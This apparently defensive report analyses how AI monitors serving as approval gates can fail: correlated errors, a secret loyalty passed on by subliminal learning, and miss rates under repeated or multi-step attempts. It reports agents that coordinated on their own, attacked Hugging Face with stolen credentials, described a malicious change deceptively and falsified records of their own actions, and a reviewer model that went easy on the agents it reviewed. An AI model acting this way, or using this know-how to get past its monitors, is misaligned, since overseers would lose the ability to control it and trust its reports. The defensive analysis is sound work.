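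Some shared errors come from the rule itself. Two monitors with nothing in common could both release the order for the 200 cargo drones, because neither would count them as weapons. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which is about using AI models to check AI-written software, points out that all checkers, however many there are, judge the work against a specification that they didn't write and can't question. Writing the rule more clearly would help here, but adding a third monitor probably wouldn't.

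### The same loyalty in both models

The most direct way to give the monitor and the main model the same loyalty is to train it into each of them. Somebody could also train it into an earlier model that the project uses to build both. Less obviously, the monitor could pick it up from the main model by accident, through a process called subliminal learning.

Cloud and colleagues first demonstrated subliminal learning in 2025. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the experiment:

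1. The researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats.
2. They ask the teacher to continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
3. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers in the right format.
4. They fine-tune a "student" model on the remaining lists, without the instruction about cats.
5. They ask the student for its favourite animal, and it names cats much more often than before.

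The transfer worked reliably with OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and for some animals with a small open-weight model. Cloud and colleagues' explanation is that when the teacher and student have the same starting weights, training the student to imitate any of the teacher's outputs also moves it towards the teacher in other respects. They found no transfer between models with independent starting weights.

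A project could easily build the monitor from a smaller version of the main model's base and ask the main model to write the training examples. If the main model had a secret loyalty, the examples could pass it to the monitor even if people read every one and found nothing wrong. Reading them more carefully might not help. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, replaced a teacher model's lists of numbers with artificial lists that matched only how often each number appeared. In one family of small models, the artificial lists still produced 40% to 92% of the effect of the teacher's lists.

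Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues consider it a fragile by-product of LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves computation by training a small add-on instead of the whole model. In their experiments, the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on using the same system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation) in training and testing. One student model that had learned from a teacher model that favored wolves named wolves in 50% of its answers under the training prompt but in only 13% with no prompt, compared with 9% before training. But a monitor usually runs under the same instructions all the time, so a project can't count on a change of prompt to protect it.

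Tang and colleagues did get transfer when they trained all the weights of a small model. Contrary to the earlier results, they also found some transfer between models with different starting weights, training data, sizes and architectures, but it was much weaker. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students favoured the teacher's animal more than any student in the control group did, typically by 35 percentage points. When the starting weights and the order of the training data both differed, 19% of students did, typically by less than one point, though a few of those rose by up to 61 points. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) suggests that transfer is weaker between different models because the student learns a particular shift in the model's internal activity, and part of this shift has its effect only in the model it came from.

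Nief et al. and Tang et al. mostly tested simple preferences for animals, trees or colours. A loyalty that affects only one person's requests is more complicated, and their experiments don't establish that it would transfer. Still, a project can easily avoid most of the risk by having an unrelated model write the monitor's training examples.

A shared loyalty would also be hard to detect by measuring correlation. If two otherwise independent checks each miss 10% of covered requests, they both miss the same request 1% of the time. A shared loyalty that affected one covered request in a hundred would raise that to about 2%, which could easily be mistaken for ordinary shared error.

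### Agents that coordinated without being asked

The best evidence that AI systems can coordinate on their own initiative comes from a security incident at OpenAI in July 2026. The company was testing tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, and intended each agent to work alone. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), some agents found a way to leave messages for one another. Over the next few days, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the resulting message board. Roughly 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to learn how the exercises were scored.

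The agents were surprisingly organised. One agent gave out about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Others ran experiments that would inform the group but were likely to make them fail their own exercise. Over 90% of the 533 agents using the board when the attack began soon took part. Their written reasoning showed they knew the attack was outside their task. They joined partly because they thought it would help the group and partly from what METR calls a general inclination to help their "peers".

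None of this involved a monitor colluding with the model it was supposed to check. The agents were all doing the same kind of exercise and trying to get a passing score, so they shared a goal that a monitor and a main model might not share. Many of the exercises were impossible to complete as intended, which encouraged cheating. OpenAI had also trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases, according to one researcher whom METR interviewed. METR had six days on site and couldn't run the internal model behind about 95% of the agents. The incident shows that models can start to cooperate without being asked, but it doesn't establish how likely a monitor would be to cooperate with the model it checks.

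METR's own investigation resembled a gate more closely. It had about 1,300 very long transcripts to review, so it relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that ran about 5% of the agents. METR found that this reviewer often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. One agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, with a harmless-sounding description, and the reviewer's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When METR asked for a second review, the model replied that the first might have overstated the problem, because the other agents on the board had approved the change.

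That resembles the misjudged consent in Claude Code's auto mode. In an approval gate, a monitor that reasoned like this might release the plan for the commanders because another AI system had approved it. METR found no specific sign that the reviewer was lying, but it couldn't rule that out. Poor judgement, an unintended preference for similar models or deliberate leniency could each have produced the same summary. METR believes better prompts would have fixed part of the problem.

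### Too weak to understand or too strong to trust

Trusted monitoring deliberately uses the weaker model as the checker. Hossain and colleagues' results provide a statistical argument for this, because they imply that a much less accurate model can be the better second check. Their leading models were wrong about 8% of the time and their small open-weight ones about 34%, but when they paired a leading model with a small one, the average error correlation was only 0.07. According to the joint-miss formula, two leading models with a correlation of 0.56 would both be wrong on 4.8% of cases, while a leading model and a small one would both be wrong on 3.6%.

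Relying on this has two problems. First, if the small model also had a 34% false-alarm rate, it would flag nearly 3,400 of the project's 9,950 ordinary requests each month. The project would have to raise the monitor's threshold for flagging, and the monitor would then miss more of the requests it should catch. Second, if the main model becomes capable enough, there may be requests that a weak monitor can't understand at all, whereas the small models in that study could at least attempt the questions. A small model could probably count the commanders in a transfer plan, but it might not notice that the plan leaves every garrison near the capital under officers who once served together. For requests like that, its miss rate approaches 100%, and the two checks together miss as much as the stronger one alone.

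A strong monitor is more likely to notice the garrisons, but it is harder to examine and probably shares more of the main model's blind spots. If it is nearly as capable as the main model, the developers' reasons for distrusting the main model may also apply to it.

Someone could also train a loyalty into a weak monitor. Tang and colleagues transmitted preferences between models with 160 million parameters, which is very few by current standards.

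A project can get some of the advantages of both by running a strong and a weak monitor on every request and letting either one send it to the approvers, as with the probe and the separate classifier. The project can act on the strong monitor's flags without trusting it very much, because a wrong flag only wastes time. It could also make the weak monitor's job easier by giving it specific factual questions. For example, a small model could use a list of bases to answer "Does this plan change the command of more than one unit within an hour's drive of parliament?" without understanding the purpose of the question.

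### Keeping the two models apart

Buying the monitor from a different company reduces correlated errors less than one might expect. Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 between three models from Google. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* explains that companies train on overlapping public text, sometimes build on the same base models, and test against the same benchmarks. Using a different kind of model may not be enough either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that the errors of language models were also correlated with those of another type of automated judge.

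A monitor from a different developer is a much better safeguard against a secret loyalty. The head of the project may control one company's training but is less likely to control two, and subliminal transfer between unrelated models appears weak. The project should still ask how the monitor was trained, because a model from another company may have learned from the main model's outputs.

Cutting off contact between the models makes active coordination harder. The monitor should return only a score, keep no memory that the main model can write to, and share no storage or tools with it. The agents in the Hugging Face incident left their messages in a system for installing software, which OpenAI hadn't set up for communication, so the project would have to check everything that both models can reach. METR found that agents had falsified some records of their own actions in at least 7% of the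 transcripts, although only in small tests. Separate software should therefore write the gate's log somewhere the main model can't alter it.

A monitor can't be completely isolated, since it has to read something the main model produced. Withholding the main model's explanations from the monitor, as auto mode does, removes the easiest way to influence it. Reading the main model's reasoning might expose an attempt to coordinate, but OpenAI found that Astra's written reasoning was less reliable for monitoring than its predecessor's, mainly in tests that told the model to evade monitoring. Isolation also doesn't prevent correlated errors or remove a loyalty that both models already have.

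Planted test requests can help with all three problems, provided the project tests the two models together. Suppose the evaluators send 200 invented covered requests through the live gate and each model misses 20. If the errors are independent, about two requests should get past both models. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, about 11 should. To look for a loyalty, the evaluators could submit some of the requests under different names. To look for favouritism, they could disguise which model wrote a plan. The requests have to look real, with believable records behind them, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual.

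People can also read a random sample of what both models released. Their mistakes are probably less like the models'. Kohli estimated that human annotators were equivalent to 5.8 independent judges, compared with 2.2 for the nine models on the same questions. But independent reviewers are of little use if they aren't accurate. The figures from Anthropic's August study imply a correlation of only about 0.09 between the testers' misses and the classifier's, yet the testers caught very few of the commands that the classifier allowed. The sample should therefore be small enough for people to read each plan properly.

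## How many missed requests an approval rule can tolerate

Even two checks that rarely fail together will let some covered requests through, so a project has to decide how many misses it can accept. For auto mode, Anthropic concluded that this depends on what users would otherwise do. A classifier that misses 17% of overreaching actions is a big improvement for users who would have let the agent run unchecked, but arguably a step backwards for those who would have carefully approved every action by hand.

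The miss rate an approval rule can tolerate depends largely on whether one missed request is enough to do the harm. A finished plan to replace forty commanders may be all that a coup needs from the AI, whereas somebody building a secret loyalty into a model might have to get several requests past the monitor, for data, computing power and deployment. The tolerable rate also depends on whether the requester can reword a held request and try again, and whether later review can still undo the result. Reviewers can delete a disloyal model before anyone deploys it. They can also cancel transfer orders before the officers move, but the head of the project would still know the plan.

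### An invented day of 100,000 requests

Suppose a government's system handles 100,000 requests a day, 5 of which are covered by the approval rule. This project is much busier than the one in the earlier examples. It is invented, as are the costs and probabilities used for it below.

The table uses some published error rates. The 17% and 0.4% are for auto mode's two stages together, and the 6.6% and 8.5% are for its first stage alone. The 0.05% is the share of live traffic that the final system of Cunningham and colleagues flagged, which only approximates a false-alarm rate. Nobody has shown that one monitor can achieve both a 0.05% false-alarm rate and a 17% miss rate on requests like these.

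| Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Covered requests missed per day | Ordinary requests held per day | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17% | 0.4% | 0.85 | 400 | 1.0% |
| 17% | 0.05% | 0.85 | 50 | 7.7% |
| 6.6% | 8.5% | 0.33 | 8,500 | 0.05% |

With a 17% miss rate, the monitor misses about 310 covered requests a year. Most of these would come from honest staff, and the approvers would have allowed them. But if one covered request in 100 is an attempted abuse, the project faces about 18 attempts a year, and the monitor misses about three of them.

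### What each queue does to the approvers

At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, the gate flags about 404 requests a day. If each takes ten minutes to read, the project needs twelve panels of three approvers, each reading for almost six hours a day. Only one flagged request in 97 is covered by the approval rule, so a panel would see one of these about every three working days, and approval fatigue is likely. The gate should assign requests to panels at random, or the head of the project could learn which panel is the most lenient.

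At a false alarm rate of 0.05%, the gate flags about 54 requests. Two panels could split them and each finish in less than five hours. Each panel would see about two covered requests a day, so the approvers would have good reason to keep reading carefully.

The 8,500 false alarms in the last row would require more than 700 approvers. A queue that long can cancel out the benefit of a better monitor. Let *m* be the monitor's miss rate and *a* the share of flagged abuses that the approvers carelessly allow. The share of abuses that get past the whole gate is then

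m + (1 − m)a

If the monitor misses 17% of the requests that should be refused (*m*) and attentive approvers wrongly allow 10% of the rest, 25% get through. If the project cuts *m* to 6.6% but the longer queue makes approvers wrongly allow half of the rest, 53% get through.

### Repeated attempts and plans with several steps

The monitor flags a single attempt with probability 1 − *m*. If a requester makes *n* independent attempts, the probability that at least one gets through is therefore

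1 − (1 − m)ⁿ

If the monitor misses 17% of the requests that need several people's approval, and each miss is independent, someone who makes ten such requests has an 84% chance that at least one will be missed. To keep that chance below 5%, the project would need a miss rate of about 0.5%.

A requester whose plan needs several covered requests is in a weaker position. If the plan needs *k* of them, and a flag on any one would expose it, the probability that all of them get through is

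mᵏ

If a monitor independently misses each request that needs approval 17% of the time, the chance that it misses all five requests in a five-step plan is about one in 7,000. But if the requester can try each step ten times without consequences, the chance of getting all five past the monitor rises to 43%. This is another reason to attach a requester's earlier attempts to each flagged case.

Suppose the project will accept a 1% chance that a given plot gets past the monitor and any later review. The miss rate it can tolerate then depends heavily on the circumstances.

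| Circumstances | Highest tolerable miss rate |
|---|---|
| One request is enough, and the requester has ten attempts | 0.1% |
| One request is enough, and the requester has one attempt | 1% |
| One request is enough, but later review undoes nine misses in ten | 10% |
| Five requests must all get through, with one attempt each | 40% |

The 40% figure is dangerously optimistic because it rests on the assumption that the five misses are independent. If a monitor releases one request because the request mentions a "seasonal rotation", it will probably release the next four for the same reason. The table below shows how much this dependence matters when the average miss rate is 17%.

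| Relation between misses | At least one of ten attempts gets through | All five requests get through |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 84% | 0.014% |
| Correlation of 0.5 | 41% | 4.8% |
| All the same | 17% | 17% |

The figures for a correlation of 0.5 assume that the chance of a miss varies between plots according to a beta distribution, a standard way to model a varying proportion. Correlation makes repeating similar requests less useful but makes a plan with several steps far more likely to succeed.

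In tests of prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in text that a model will read, repeated attempts succeeded less often than the formula for independent attempts predicts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that a very strong attack worked 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. Independent attempts would have reached 38% within ten and 99% within 100. VentureBeat reports that when Opus 4.6 controlled a graphical interface without extra safeguards, attacks worked 17.8% of the time on one attempt and 78.6% within 200, where independence would predict near certainty. For Opus 5, Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes 0.2% on one attempt and 2.0% within 15, compared with about 3% if the attempts were independent.

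These tests measured whether attackers could hijack a model, which is a different task from sorting requests. They still suggest that a project shouldn't rely much on correlation between attempts for protection, since attackers were about ten times as likely to succeed against Opus 5 with 15 attempts as with one. A requester who learns from each flag could also succeed more often than the formula predicts.

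Once one request succeeds, reusing the same method can make the later steps easy. Of the 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in the 2025 classifiers that Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt, four could be used to get answers to all eight test questions. Testers reported needing 27 hours on average to find one of the four. The probability that a five-step plan succeeds may therefore be closer to the chance of finding one such method than to *m*⁵.

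### When a request is worth flagging

A project can work out its threshold from the costs of a miss and a review. Let *p* be the probability that a request is covered, *B* the average harm that review would avoid if it is, and *C* the cost of the review. Holding the request costs *C*, whether or not it is covered. Releasing it costs *p* × *B* on average, in harm that the approvers would have prevented. The gate should therefore flag the request when

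p × B > C, or equivalently p > C / B

Suppose an abusive plan for military appointments would do $100 million of harm, one covered request in 100 is abusive, and the approvers would stop half the abuses that reached them. Then *B* is $100 million × 0.01 × 0.5, or $500,000. If the approvers' time and the delay cost $200, the threshold is 0.04%, or one in 2,500. If later reviewers could reverse 80% of the harm anyway, *B* falls to $100,000 and the threshold rises to 0.2%.

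The threshold of 0.30 in the earlier examples looks much too high by this standard. At $200 per review, it makes sense only if reviewing a covered request avoids about $667 of harm, which would mean that an abusive plan causes about $133,000 of harm.

The rule only works if *p* is the actual probability that a request is covered, and a monitor's raw score may not be. Suppose developers train the monitor on examples of which half are covered. A score of 0.9 then means odds of 9 to 1 that a request is covered. But in the invented project's traffic, only 1 request in 20,000 is covered, so the starting odds are 1 to 19,999 instead of 1 to 1. The same score there means odds of 9 to 19,999, or a probability of about 0.045%, which is barely above the 0.04% threshold.

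*C* also rises as the queue grows, because each new case takes time from the others. If the approvers can properly read only 50 cases a day, the gate should send them the 50 with the highest *p* × *B*. The project should hire more approvers if the 51st case would also have been worth reading.

For some uses, *B* is above $4 million, so even a request with an average chance of being covered would be worth a $200 review. The project doesn't need a score for these requests and should hold all of them, for instance every order to more than a fixed number of armed drones.

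The staff who run the gate can measure *C*, but the approvers shouldn't have the final say on it, because overstating the burden would lighten their workload. Outside evaluators can check whether *p* matches how often flagged requests turn out to be covered. *B* is a political judgement about how bad a purge of the officer corps would be, so nobody can measure it. If the head of the project set *B*, they could choose a low value for military appointments, which would raise the threshold and let the plan for a purge through without approval. A legislature could instead publish a value for each kind of use and require the approvers' consent to lower it.

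### How many tests a claim needs

A monitor with a miss rate of *m* has a probability of (1 − *m*)ⁿ of passing *n* independent tests without a miss. To claim with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below *m*, the project needs enough tests to bring that probability down to 5%:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − m) ≈ 3 / m

The project needs about 300 tests without a miss to support a miss rate under 1%, and about 3,000 to support a rate under 0.1%, which is the rate needed against a requester with ten attempts. If the monitor misses one test, the project needs about 470 tests in total to support a rate under 1%.

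Real covered requests are too rare to provide these numbers quickly. At five a day, collecting 3,000 would take the project 20 months, even if somebody identified every one, including those the monitor missed.

Auto mode's 17% miss rate rests on only 52 cases, so the true rate could be anywhere from roughly 9% to 30%. At those rates, the invented project would miss between 0.45 and 1.5 requests a day. Narrowing the range to two percentage points on either side would take about 1,350 cases. False alarms are much easier to measure because ordinary requests are plentiful. The 0.4% false alarm rate comes from 10,000 actions, so the project could hold roughly 290 to 540 ordinary requests a day.

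The tests also have to differ. Suppose the evaluators write 30 transfer plans and word each one ten ways. If the monitor's errors on different wordings of the same plan have a correlation of 0.5, the 300 tests are equivalent to about 55 independent ones. Passing them all would only support a claim that the miss rate is under 5.4%.

### Why invented tests may not carry over

Testing a monitor on many invented requests can give a precise estimate of its miss rate that is still wrong for real requests. Auto mode missed 5.7% of synthetic data leaks, with a statistical range of about 4% to 7%, but it missed 17% of real overreaching actions. The two sets contained different kinds of action, so the use of invented tests doesn't explain the whole gap. Still, a project that relied on the 5.7% figure would expect to miss 0.29 requests a day and might miss three times as many.

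Invented requests can be easier for the monitor to catch than real ones. Someone asked to invent a request that the rule covers will tend to make it look covered, while a person planning an abuse will try to make it look ordinary. If the same model wrote the tests and the training examples, the tests will also be in a style the monitor was trained on. And invented requests rarely come with months of believable records, which the head's office could supply for a real one.

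*Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, warns that results can depend heavily on how closely a test resembles real use, including the tools available, the financial incentives and any limits on the number of requests. Many developers therefore give their testers at least as much access as they expect an attacker to have. For an approval gate, testers would get the same access as the head of the project. They would know the rule and the threshold, and could ask colleagues to create supporting paperwork.

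### From test results to acceptable risk

Developers can use a safety case to argue that a miss rate is low enough. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes two kinds of safety case for misuse. Developers making an inability case argue that the model can't do the harm, while those making a control case accept that it can and rely on safeguards. Only a control case would work for the invented project, because any AGI could write a plan to replace forty commanders.

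Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, show how a hypothetical developer might argue that its AI assistant adds little risk:

1. Experts write a representative set of harmful requests.
2. A red team, people paid to attack the safeguards, tries to get the requests answered. The developer records how long each success takes and adds time for banned accounts.
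3. Experts estimate how many people attempt the harm each year, how long they persist and how likely they are to succeed after a given time with an unprotected model.
4. The developer accounts for the time the attackers would lose to the safeguards, and calculates how much risk the assistant adds.
5. It releases the assistant only if this is below a threshold. It then keeps testing, and strengthens the safeguards or restricts access within a month if the risk is about to exceed the threshold.

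The calculation of the yearly risk is

R = aD ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where *a* is the number of attempts a year, *D* the damage from a success, *f*(*t*) the distribution of the time attackers invest, and *p*(*t*) the probability that an attempt of length *t* succeeds. The safeguards reduce *p*(*t*). Suppose five people a year each invest 60 days, and an unprotected model would give each a 10% chance of success. If evading the safeguards takes 40 of those days, they have 20 left for the work itself. If 20 days with an unprotected model would give a 1% chance, expected successes fall from 0.5 a year to 0.05.

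Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that this is a toy model with very uncertain inputs. Several of its assumptions also fail for an approval gate. The attackers in the model are novices who have less than $30,000 and need at least two weeks, whereas the head of the project has a government's money and may need only one request. They also say that their kind of safety case is difficult to justify where a few requests can cause significant harm. A month to respond is also too long if the transfers start next week.

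The assumption that the safeguards will stay in place is the least transferable to approval rules. Clymer and colleagues support it partly by arguing that nobody outside the developer is likely to be both motivated and able to remove the safeguards. An approval rule is meant to restrain someone inside the project, who may have both the motive and the ability to remove it.

The method is still useful because it makes a project add up the whole risk and compare it with a target. The invented project faces about 18 attempted abuses a year. If 25% of them get past the monitor and the approvers, and later review reverses 80% of those, about 0.9 a year succeed. If the target is one successful abuse every ten years, even a perfect monitor wouldn't meet it. Approvers who wrongly allow 10% of the abuses they see would let through enough that about 0.4 a year would still succeed after later review.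 The project would also have to improve the approvers' work or the later review.

Published safety arguments often lack such numbers. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) found that the case, which concerns scheming rather than misuse, set no numerical targets for reducing risk and left the remaining risk unknown. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer's suggestion that monitors should detect harmful behaviour "with a high recall rate", meaning they should miss little of it, but gives no figure.

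*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) warns that a badly made safety case can become paperwork that rubber-stamps a safety argument. An approval gate would be especially vulnerable to this if the project's head commissioned its safety case. An outside body should therefore set the target before anyone runs the tests.

### Published results on requests to seize power

Nobody appears to have published a monitor's miss rate on requests for help seizing power. The closest available figures show how often main models refuse such requests themselves.

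In the tests for *PowerBench*, 24 models refused 23.6% of requests to take power from somebody else. They refused 13.8% when the target was an individual and 41.3% when it was a whole society. The 58.7% of society-level requests they didn't refuse isn't a miss rate, because some requests are set in fiction and none specifies a method, so helping isn't always a mistake. The models also had no approval rule to apply, and they refused 20.3% of comparison requests that shifted no power, so the test partly measures general caution.

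In March 2026, Hall's *The Dictatorship Eval* tested five models on 138 authoritarian scenarios. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted every direct request, while Grok 4 complied with half and DeepSeek V3.2 with nearly 80%. But when the authoritarian purpose was visible only in the code they had to edit, all five complied almost every time. GPT-5.4 fixed a bug in a social credit database without questioning what the database was for. AI judges scored the answers, and Hall had not yet checked a sample against human ratings. He also points out that his test can't show what someone with special access inside a government or AI company could get a model to do.

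Anthropic has added a multi-turn test on election integrity to its evaluations. Opus 5 gave fewer failed and borderline responses than Opus 4.8, but this test also measures the main model's answers rather than a monitor's decisions.

Evaluators could adapt Hall's coding scenarios to measure a monitor's miss rate. In one test, the head's office might ask the main model to fix the sorting in a spreadsheet whose columns rank officers by loyalty. A monitor that read only the request would probably let it through, so evaluators should run the test with and without the spreadsheet attached.
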